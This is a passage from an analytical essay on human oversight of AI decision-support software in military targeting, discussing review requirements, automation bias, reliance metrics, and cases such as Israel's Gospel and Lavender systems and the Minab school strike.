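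None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence act in July, while Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). Congress still had to negotiate a final text in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

British and NATO policies are wider in scope and less specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI apply across defence, not only to weapons. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for clear human responsibility and for ways to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A headquarters that followed these principles would still have to decide what the software does when the supply officer hasn't answered by 06:00.

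### Reviewing every target at every stage

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose filling the gap in US policy by adding decision support to Directive 3000.09. Their most demanding proposal would require people to carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. They also propose making one person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves decision-support software, requiring a legal review of the software, and preserving logs and readable traces of the model's reasoning. The logs would help investigators more than the traces, because language models' explanations can be unreliable.

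All this reviewing could use up the time the software saves. Suppose the software frees ten planners for nine hours each, or 90 person-hours, on a day with 300 targets. If people review each target at four stages before the attack and take five minutes each time, they need 100 person-hours, which leaves the headquarters slightly worse off than without the software. Four such reviews in a row would also take 20 minutes, which is too long if the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in 12.

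Later reviews can be shorter, which weakens the objection. If the first review takes five minutes and the other three take one minute each to check what has changed, the total falls to 40 person-hours, and the crew has four minutes left to act against the launcher. The proposal also applies to targets, not to every way of attacking them, so the thousands of solutions that software produced in DASH 2 would not each have needed a review.

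One-minute reviews are useful only if each reviewer checks something new, which did not happen in the three meetings on the Belgrade target. A rule that requires four reviews should therefore give each reviewer a different question and, where possible, a different source. The first might use the original image to check what the object is, and the last might check whether anyone has moved in since. The last reviewer also needs the authority to stop the strike without first proving that the target is wrong.

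## Whether the person who approves still decides

The last reviewer before a strike may have the authority to stop it but never use that authority. Every recommendation may have been sound, or her approval may be empty, meaning that she would have approved almost anything the software recommended. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person at the end of a process built on AI may provide only the appearance of control. Commanders and developers reply that people still make the decisions.

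### The argument that approval can be empty

The argument has four premises:

1. The software selects what the person sees.
2. It ranks the options, so the person starts from its favourite.
3. It sets the pace at which recommendations arrive.
4. A person who sees selected evidence, in the software's order and with little time, will rarely reach a different answer from the software's.

If all four are true, the choice is largely made before the person sees anything. Suppose software scans 5,000 buildings, shows an officer 40 of them, puts a warehouse at the top and gives her 90 seconds. She only has time to read one page about one building and confirm that the page looks normal.

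A commander who approves a plan has always seen only the plans her staff developed, and few people would say that she decided nothing. But she can ask a staff officer why he dropped a river crossing, and a second officer may disagree with him in front of her. Software would need to list what it left out, and why, to give her a similar chance to challenge the selection.

What the software selects also matters. An officer who sees 40 buildings out of 5,000 is still free to reject all 40. But if the screen shows a warehouse's military history and not last month's photograph of children in the yard, she may approve the strike in good faith and be wrong.

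Ranking has less influence on a yes-or-no approval than on a choice between options. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) claim that early AI tools for intelligence work have already narrowed the choices people perceive before any review begins. They give no data, but researchers could easily test the claim by showing comparable officers the same five options in different orders. If officers choose whichever option is listed first 80 percent of the time, the ranking determines most of their decisions. The ranking only saves them time if they choose the same option wherever it appears.

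Software makes a fast pace possible, but commanders and politicians choose it, so they are responsible for it rather than the software. A commander could use the same software to prepare 300 targets carefully or 1,000 quickly. Still, who is responsible makes little difference to a reviewer who has only 90 seconds.

Bode cites research showing that people often defer to automated output, a tendency called automation bias, and that they do so more under stress. In war, there is therefore a serious risk that the person who approves the software's output doesn't really decide, but this isn't inevitable.

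A fair test of whether the officer decided is whether her answer would have changed if the facts had been different. If she would also have approved the strike had the warehouse been a school, she did not decide that it was a lawful target, regardless of what she signed. She may still have decided something else, such as whether to strike that night.

Even then, the software may not have made the decision. An analyst who labelled the building years ago, an engineer who set a threshold and a general who demanded more targets may have made it together. Bode similarly criticises the focus on the last person in the process because it draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data.

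### What commanders and developers reply

Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), has said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that people keep the final authority, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Cooper may well be right about who signs, but his reply doesn't answer the argument, which already assumes that a person signs.

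A better reply is that people will use the hours they save to judge targets, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for air planning. Hawkins, however, promised faster decisions. An armed force could support this reply by publishing the average time its staff spent reviewing a target before and after adopting the software.

Slow work also included some accidental checking. Annett and Giordano argue that friction used to force people to pause and reflect. A clerk who spends 20 minutes copying a target's details from one system to another may notice that the address belongs to a clinic. Nobody designed the copying as a review, so when software takes it over, people are unlikely to add another check in its place.

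### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose software produces 100 recommendations an hour and each takes ten minutes to review properly. Each hour's recommendations would then require 1,000 minutes of review, or about 17 people working without a pause. If each person takes a ten-minute break every hour, the headquarters needs 20 reviewers.

| Time spent on each recommendation | Reviewers needed for 100 an hour |
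|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 9 |
| 2 minutes | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 1 |

If the software produced 100 recommendations an hour, three reviewers dividing the work would have 108 seconds for each. If they took ten minutes instead, they would finish 18 an hour and have a backlog of 656 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Their commander can find more reviewers, slow the software down or accept quicker reviews. Quicker reviews are the easiest choice because nobody has to order them or budget for them.

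Sorting the recommendations first would help. If 80 of the 100 are routine and need one minute each, while the other 20 need ten minutes each, five people can do the work. But whoever sorts them is making an important decision. A building that has been on a list of military sites for years would probably go in the routine pile, even if part of it had since become a school.

A reviewer's record can also suggest whether she is catching mistakes. If a system's recommendations are wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves all 500 she sees would be expected to have missed about ten errors. If errors are independent, the chance that all 500 were correct is about 1 in 24,000.

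The same record would look different if the software were better. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, a batch of 500 would contain no mistakes about 61 percent of the time, and approving everything could be correct. The number of rejections is therefore hard to interpret without a separate estimate of the error rate. A quota for rejections would not help either, because a reviewer who has to reject ten recommendations could reject ten good ones and approve ten bad ones.

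### Conditions for a real review

Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. An officer could formally have this ability, including a "reject" button, but have no evidence that would give her a reason to press it. Five conditions make the definition easier to check.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A sign that it is missing |
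|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Time to open the evidence and change her mind | Hard cases take her no longer than easy ones |
| Independent evidence | A source that the recommendation didn't rely on, such as a new photograph | Every record she opens comes from one database |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Knowledge of what the software doesn't check | She assumes it would warn her about old data |
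| A workable alternative | Another target, weapon or time that is ready to use | If she rejects the target, the aircraft must return with their bombs |
| Freedom to refuse | The right to stop a strike because of a reasonable doubt, without punishment | Her superior counts approvals per shift |

Independent evidence probably matters most. An extra hour with the same wrong record would have done little to help the reviewers of the Belgrade target. Freedom to refuse is the hardest to check, because an officer may have the right to refuse but expect that refusing would damage her career. Logs would help with both if they recorded what she opened and how long she spent on it, as well as her approval.

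Some decisions, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile, leave no time for a real review. It would be more honest to admit this and have a commander decide earlier, by setting the conditions under which the air defence battery may fire. The commander can spend a week on those conditions and test them against past flights.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza is the best-known alleged case of human approval becoming a formality. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, marks people as suspected members of armed groups, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham.

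In a November 2023 statement, the Israeli military said the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said a machine had generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, where people used to produce about 50 a year. He said Israel attacked half of the machine's targets. That suggests some filtering after the software made its suggestions, though it doesn't establish how carefully anyone checked the targets Israel attacked.

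The claims about Lavender are more serious and harder to verify. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. By their account, the army approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that superiors pressed them for more targets.

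The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute may be about words, because both descriptions could fit a database that combines records and scores each person. The disagreement about review is more substantial. A rule requiring analysts to check independently does not prove that they did, and six officers' accounts may not describe every unit or every month of the war.

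If the officers were right, their check was nearly worthless. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, and most of these would probably be men, so confirming the target's sex would catch few of the mistakes. (Being marked is not the same as being attacked, so this is not an estimate of deaths.)

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that it is difficult to identify what such software did in a particular use of force without privileged access. Public evidence indicates that Israel used software to produce targets much faster. The 20-second reviews remain an allegation, though people who say they took part have described them in detail.

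### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

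The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that it was separate from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still classified the site as military.

Staff fed the site into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. The officials said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software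 was at fault.

If the officials are right, the reviewers lacked two of the five conditions. They had no independent evidence about the building, and some misunderstood what the software checked.

They also had less time, because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, leaving Centcom's team with one person instead of ten. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take ten people about 17 hours each, and one person about 167 hours, or a week without sleep. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

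The pace was less extreme over the whole campaign. In April the White House said that more than 13,000 targets had been struck in 38 days and that all of them were legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 14 an hour. With three reviewers on duty at all times, each target could have had more than 12 minutes of one reviewer's time, so the volume alone didn't force anyone to approve targets without reviewing them.

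An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former military officials who said that the site probably came from a target list compiled over decades. According to the article, analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which software might have caught. Human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the day or two before the strike and could have asked for a computer to compare old and new images, but nobody has established whether they did.

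Both accounts can be true, because people can create a wrong record and then trust software to find the mistake. Together they suggest that an analyst made the important choice years before the final approval, without help from Maven. They also support a modest version of the developers' case. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told reporters that it has already caught some anomalies. That is a better use of AI than producing the list faster, although the feature will miss a school that appears in none of the records it searches.

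Accounts of what language models did are less consistent. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude, Anthropic's model, as ranking targets by importance within Maven and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that such a chatbot apparently was not decisive in selecting targets.

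| Claim about the strike | Who makes it | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Officials in the inquiry; UN investigators | Well supported, though the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The target record was out of date | Officials in the inquiry; Albergotti's sources | Well supported, and satellite images show the changes |
| The site went through Maven | Officials in the inquiry | Probable, but the inquiry's report is not public |
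| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials in the inquiry | Alleged; Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
| Claude ranked targets in Maven | Military Times | Disputed, and no evidence ties it to the school |
| AI chose the school by itself | Some early speculation | Not established, as Chennamkulath notes |

In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They found that the US had acted recklessly by failing to confirm that the building was a military target. They also reported that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry instead emphasised the outdated classification. Both explanations could be true, but a reviewer would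 need a recent photograph to check the classification and a second source on the commander's movements to check the intelligence. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The Pentagon's inquiry began in March on the orders of Admiral Cooper, whose command carried out the strike. A related intelligence review was also delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials described the main inquiry as almost complete, though the Pentagon still called it ongoing in October. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the inquiry's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There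 was no sign of its release by late November. Both chambers' draft defence bills would make the Pentagon hand it over.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether a person had verified the target. The report could answer that question, but even if the answer is yes, it would also need to include how long each reviewer spent on the Minab file, what they could see, and whether anyone had managed to get another target removed that week.

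## When relying on advice is right, and how reliance is measured

To judge whether a reviewer relied on the software well, someone has to know what she would have decided alone, what the software advised and what the right answer was. A count of her approvals isn't enough. Experimenters can design studies in which they know all three, and they have mostly done so with civilians doing short tasks on a screen. On average, people with AI advice do better than people without it, but not as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

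### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record.

How much an operator relies on a program can differ from how much she trusts it. A supply officer who distrusts a routing program may still follow it because the phones are down and she has nothing better. If she trusts the program, she may still override it because a driver has just told her that the bridge has collapsed.

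Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If the routing program is right on 95 percent of dry nights and 60 percent of flooded ones, a calibrated operator trusts it much more on dry nights. A single rating of her trust from one to seven has to cover both conditions, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

Averages over many people have the same problem, and trust ratings are only loosely tied to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a perfect match would show only that people who report more trust follow more advice, including bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and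 concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, such as an analyst who strikes a bakery because the software labelled it a launcher. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an analyst might never look at a real launcher because the software drew no box around it.

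Two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system killed three people in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews' bias therefore only partly explains the accidents, because their organisation had already encouraged them to rely on the machine.

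Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The example fits only loosely, because the captain's main screens didn't show the altitude reading, so he can't have rejected it.

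A sensible decision can look like bias in hindsight. If a tool is right 95 percent of the time and nothing about a case looks odd, following its advice is reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. An experimenter would still record this as over-reliance, so a single error is poor evidence that an operator relies too much on the tool. A pattern over many cases is better evidence, particularly if the operator had some way to spot the errors.

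### Two scores and 100 cases

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having people decide twice. In their experiment, 200 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Without the first answer, researchers could not tell whether a participant followed the advice or already agreed with it.

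From these answers they calculate two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**, here called the switching score, is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, out of all cases in which she was wrong and the advice was correct.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**, here called the resistance score, is the share of cases in which a person who was right resists wrong advice, out of all cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong.

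Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose an operator and an image classifier each judge whether 100 vehicles are missile launchers. She judges 70 correctly and the classifier judges 80 correctly. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right at the end: switching 0.7, resistance 0.4 | Right at the end: switching 0.7, resistance 0.8 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
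| Only the operator | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 82 | 90 |

With scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the team gets 78 cases right. That is more than the operator's 70 but fewer than the AI's 80, so she would have done better to accept all of the AI's advice. Raising her resistance score to 0.8 brings the team to 82. The most the team can get right is 90, because the operator and the AI are both wrong in the other ten cases.

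The total is 60 + 20 × switching score + 10 × resistance score. At a switching score of 0.7, the team beats the AI only if the resistance score is above 0.6.

The two scores also show whether she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose she ignored the vehicles and switched at random in 70 percent of disagreements. Her switching score would be 0.7, her resistance score would be 0.3, and the team would get 77 right. That is one fewer than in the first version of the example, so her effort to tell right advice from wrong gained one vehicle there. The two scores add up to 1 for anyone who switches at random, so a sum well above 1 is a sign that a person can tell the difference.

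A simpler measure, how often the operator ends up agreeing with the classifier when it is right, would hide this. She agrees in 74 of the 80 cases, or about 93 percent, but in 60 of those cases she had the right answer before she saw any advice.

### When to follow the advice

Whether she can do better than accepting every label depends on the kind of errors the classifier makes. If the errors are random and nothing distinguishes a wrong label from a right one, she should always follow the classifier, because here it is right more often than she is.

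Suppose that 20 of the 100 images show snow. The classifier is right in 72 of the 80 clear images but only 8 of the 20 snowy ones, while she is right 70 percent of the time in both. If she follows the classifier in clear weather and her own judgement in snow, the team gets 72 + 14 = 86 images right. To do this, she needs to know that the classifier is less accurate in snow, but she doesn't need to understand how it works.

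Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the team does better than both the person and the AI alone. By this standard, a team score of 82 passes and 78 fails. This demanding test isn't always the right one. If the law or the commander requires a person to decide, using the AI alone isn't an option, and the useful comparison is between the team's 78 and the operator's own 70. But if the aim is to sort vehicles quickly for later review, involving the operator wastes her time when the team scores below the software alone.

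### What the scores leave out

Neither score includes cases in which the human and the software are both wrong. In the example, these account for 10 of the team's 22 errors, and no improvement in her reliance on the software would remove them. Such cases matter a great deal in targeting, where an outdated database entry can mislead both the analyst and the software, so an operator with perfect test scores could still approve a strike on the wrong building.

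The scores also treat all errors as equally serious. In the first version of the example, better reliance could have prevented 12 errors, six from accepting wrong advice and six from rejecting right advice. If accepting wrong advice led to strikes on civilian lorries and rejecting right advice let launchers escape, few commanders would count the errors as equal, though they might disagree about which kind was worse. A headquarters should decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

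A low resistance score may also come with a better tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and the operator catches 2 of the errors, while another is wrong in 100 and she catches 60. Her resistance score is higher with the second tool, but 40 errors get through instead of 18.

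### People and AI together

In the 100 cases, the person and AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which is close to what researchers have found across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Working together improved on the better of the two when that was the person, but fell short when it was the AI.

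Most of those experiments used older AI that didn't generate text or images. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, and its result was much the same.

| Comparison | Result (Hedges' g) | 95 percent confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 |
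| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results, which is a moderate loss. The loss persisted after the technology changed, so the weakness of older models is unlikely to explain it.

Three things make the result in the second row less reliable. Only a small share of the experiments tested the AI alone, and they may be unusual. Choosing the winner after seeing both scores slightly overstates its lead, since part of that lead may be luck. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular headquarters.

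Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the same part. This fits the case for choosing decision points one at a time, although Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered advice, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and the experimenters randomised whether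 the advice was right.

People who knew the least about AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a beginner's overconfidence that wears off. People who did well during practice also switched less often.

Switching less isn't the same as relying on advice better, though. Half of the kinds of advice in the design were wrong, which made the advice no better than a coin toss between the two possible answers. A participant who could see the aircraft properly would have done best to ignore it. Better evidence for the paper's interpretation comes from participants who had done badly during practice. When they used AI advice, those with more background in AI were more accurate, with accuracy rising from around 50 percent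 to nearly 70 percent.

That survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
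| Correct answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, after statistical adjustment | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |

The first row illustrates how poorly average trust indicates reliance. The two groups trusted AI almost equally, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been well tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians' switching rate barely differed.

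The second row suggests a less flattering explanation. The civilians' practice results were close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to her first answer. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the groups also differed in ways that are harder to adjust for, including being surveyed three years apart. The cadets' military education may explain part of the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they say they can't prove it.

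They also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is probably far too high. Of the 1,592 easier rounds in which civilians received AI advice, 718 count as aversion. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, the civilians would have had to reject about nine-tenths of the correct advice to reach that count. The count much more likely includes people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to switch because the advice agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out for this reason.

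Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a larger study, in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. The researchers found strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that critics fear.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that soldiers simply approve what the software recommends. But the abstract gives no rates, and it doesn't say how often the rejected recommendations were right. An officer who turns down a strike because it may kill 20 civilians could be showing good judgement. An experiment is also unlikely to reproduce the pressure from superiors that Israeli officers described in Gaza. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, citing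 later reporting by the Washington Post.)

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) finds that the trust they reported depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment in which he varied nine attributes of imagined military systems, including how forces would use them and who would oversee them. The Brookings version of *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members were generally doubtful about partnering with such systems in a war against a near-equal enemy.

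These surveys can help a buyer understand why officers might resist a system, but they can't show whether officers would follow its advice when that advice is right. Lushenko (2023) gives a reason for caution, arguing in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve the use of AI they don't trust.

### Whether explanations help

Reviews of older experiments gave little support to the common hope that operators who see the software's reasons will notice when they're bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations had often failed to produce appropriate reliance and had sometimes harmed it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people with AI advice made equally good decisions whether or not the advice was explained.

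One reason is that an explanation can raise one score and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with explanations that only highlighted a case's important features. Examples increased the switching score, but they reduced the resistance score compared with no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain.

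Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on who is right more often. Suppose examples raise the operator's switching score from 0.7 to 0.8 and lower her resistance score from 0.4 to 0.3. With the classifier from the 100 cases, the team would get 79 cases right, up from 78. If she were right more often than the classifier, with 20 cases in which only she was right and 10 in which only the classifier was, the same change would lower the team's total from 75 to 74.

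Plausible written explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce unjustified rejection of advice without encouraging other users to accept more of it.

The newest results are more favourable to explanations, but mostly because explanations make people follow advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40 percent), and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. In the *AutoAnalysis* data, explanations are also associated with larger gains over people working alone. If the AI is usually right, following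 it more often would produce such gains even among people who can't spot its errors.

In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and led personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That would be an improvement if the personnel had been rejecting good advice, but explanations could do harm in a unit that already accepts too much advice.

Operators also need evidence they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations reported relying more. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because sceptical people look at more evidence.

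### Confidence scores

In the example, the operator could use a confidence score instead of snow to decide when to rely on the classifier. If the score fell whenever an image was snowy, she could follow the classifier when the score was high, use her own judgement when it was low, and reach 86 without knowing anything about the weather.

The score helps only if it tends to be lower for images the classifier gets wrong. If it were low for 20 images chosen at random, following the same rule would give about 78 right, which is worse than accepting everything. A score can also be correct on average and still mislead. Suppose a classifier gives every image a score of 0.9 and is right on all 80 clear images but only 10 of the 20 snowy ones. The score matches the classifier's overall accuracy of 90 percent, but the operator can't tell from it that the classifier is less accurate in snow. A buyer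 should therefore check the scores separately for each season, region and type of target.

There is little evidence on whether displaying AI confidence scores helps. *Does More Advice Help?* says a simple indicator may help people calibrate their reliance, while Raees and Papangelis list displaying AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. Both could be right, because a low score helps only someone who has another way to reach the answer. The civilians in the aircraft experiment would have gained little from learning that the AI was unsure, because their own answers were close to guesses.

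### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking an operator to commit to an answer before she sees the software's is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance. Cognitive forcing may help because the operator first looks at the vehicle without knowing the software's label, so a later disagreement gives her a reason to look again.

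The evidence is weaker than it could be, because 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments had people decide first in order to measure reliance. An experiment in which everyone decides first can't show what deciding first achieves. In addition, 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who may put less effort into a task than an officer whose mistake could kill someone.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may defend it, which would raise the resistance score and lower the switching score. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer. Answering first also leaves less time to consider the advice. An operator who has 72 seconds for each target and spends 50 of them on her own judgement has 22 left to read the advice and resolve any disagreement.

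Deciding before seeing the advice therefore makes most sense for choices that can't be undone and that leave time for a second look. For routine work, a headquarters could hide the advice at first in one case out of ten, which would also show how its operators rely on the software. This would take a long time and require a reliable way to establish the right answers afterwards. If the operator is right and the software wrong in a tenth of cases, 1,000 cases would yield about 100 first judgements and only ten tests of whether she resists wrong advice. An operator with a true resistance score of 0.4 could easily resist in two of those ten tests, or in six.

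## Training operators to know when to rely on advice

An operator may accept wrong advice because nobody has told her when the software tends to be wrong. Knowing that the classifier struggled in snow was enough for the operator and the software together to beat the software alone. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not have helped her, because it applies equally to the clear images.

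### What to teach for each decision point

CSET recommends training operators thoroughly in what a decision support system can and can't do. For a single decision point, that means teaching five things, which the table applies to an imaginary tool that suggests routes for ammunition convoys.

| What the operator must learn | For the convoy tool | How a trainer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers built and tested it for | Routes for trucks of up to 20 tonnes, tested in summer | Give her a 40-tonne load and see whether she stops |
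| Which inputs it lacks | Damage that nobody has reported | Have a driver ring her about a new crater |
| How it typically fails | It treats a road with no recent reports as open | Ask which of three suggested routes she trusts least, and why |
| Which cues signal a failure | The latest report on the road is more than 12 hours old | Hide one old report among ten fresh ones, with the clock running |
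| How to do the step without it | Plan from a map and ring two units along the route | Switch the tool off |

The checks use cases because an operator can recite that the tool doesn't account for unreported damage and still send a convoy down a road no one has reported on. Operators also need the skill in the last row, planning a route themselves, to use the others. An operator who spots a failure but can't plan a route can only accept the bad one or delay the trucks.

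Developers can fill in the first two rows before the tool arrives. Operators will discover many of the failures and cues themselves, like the soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather worsened, so someone in the unit has to keep the list current.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

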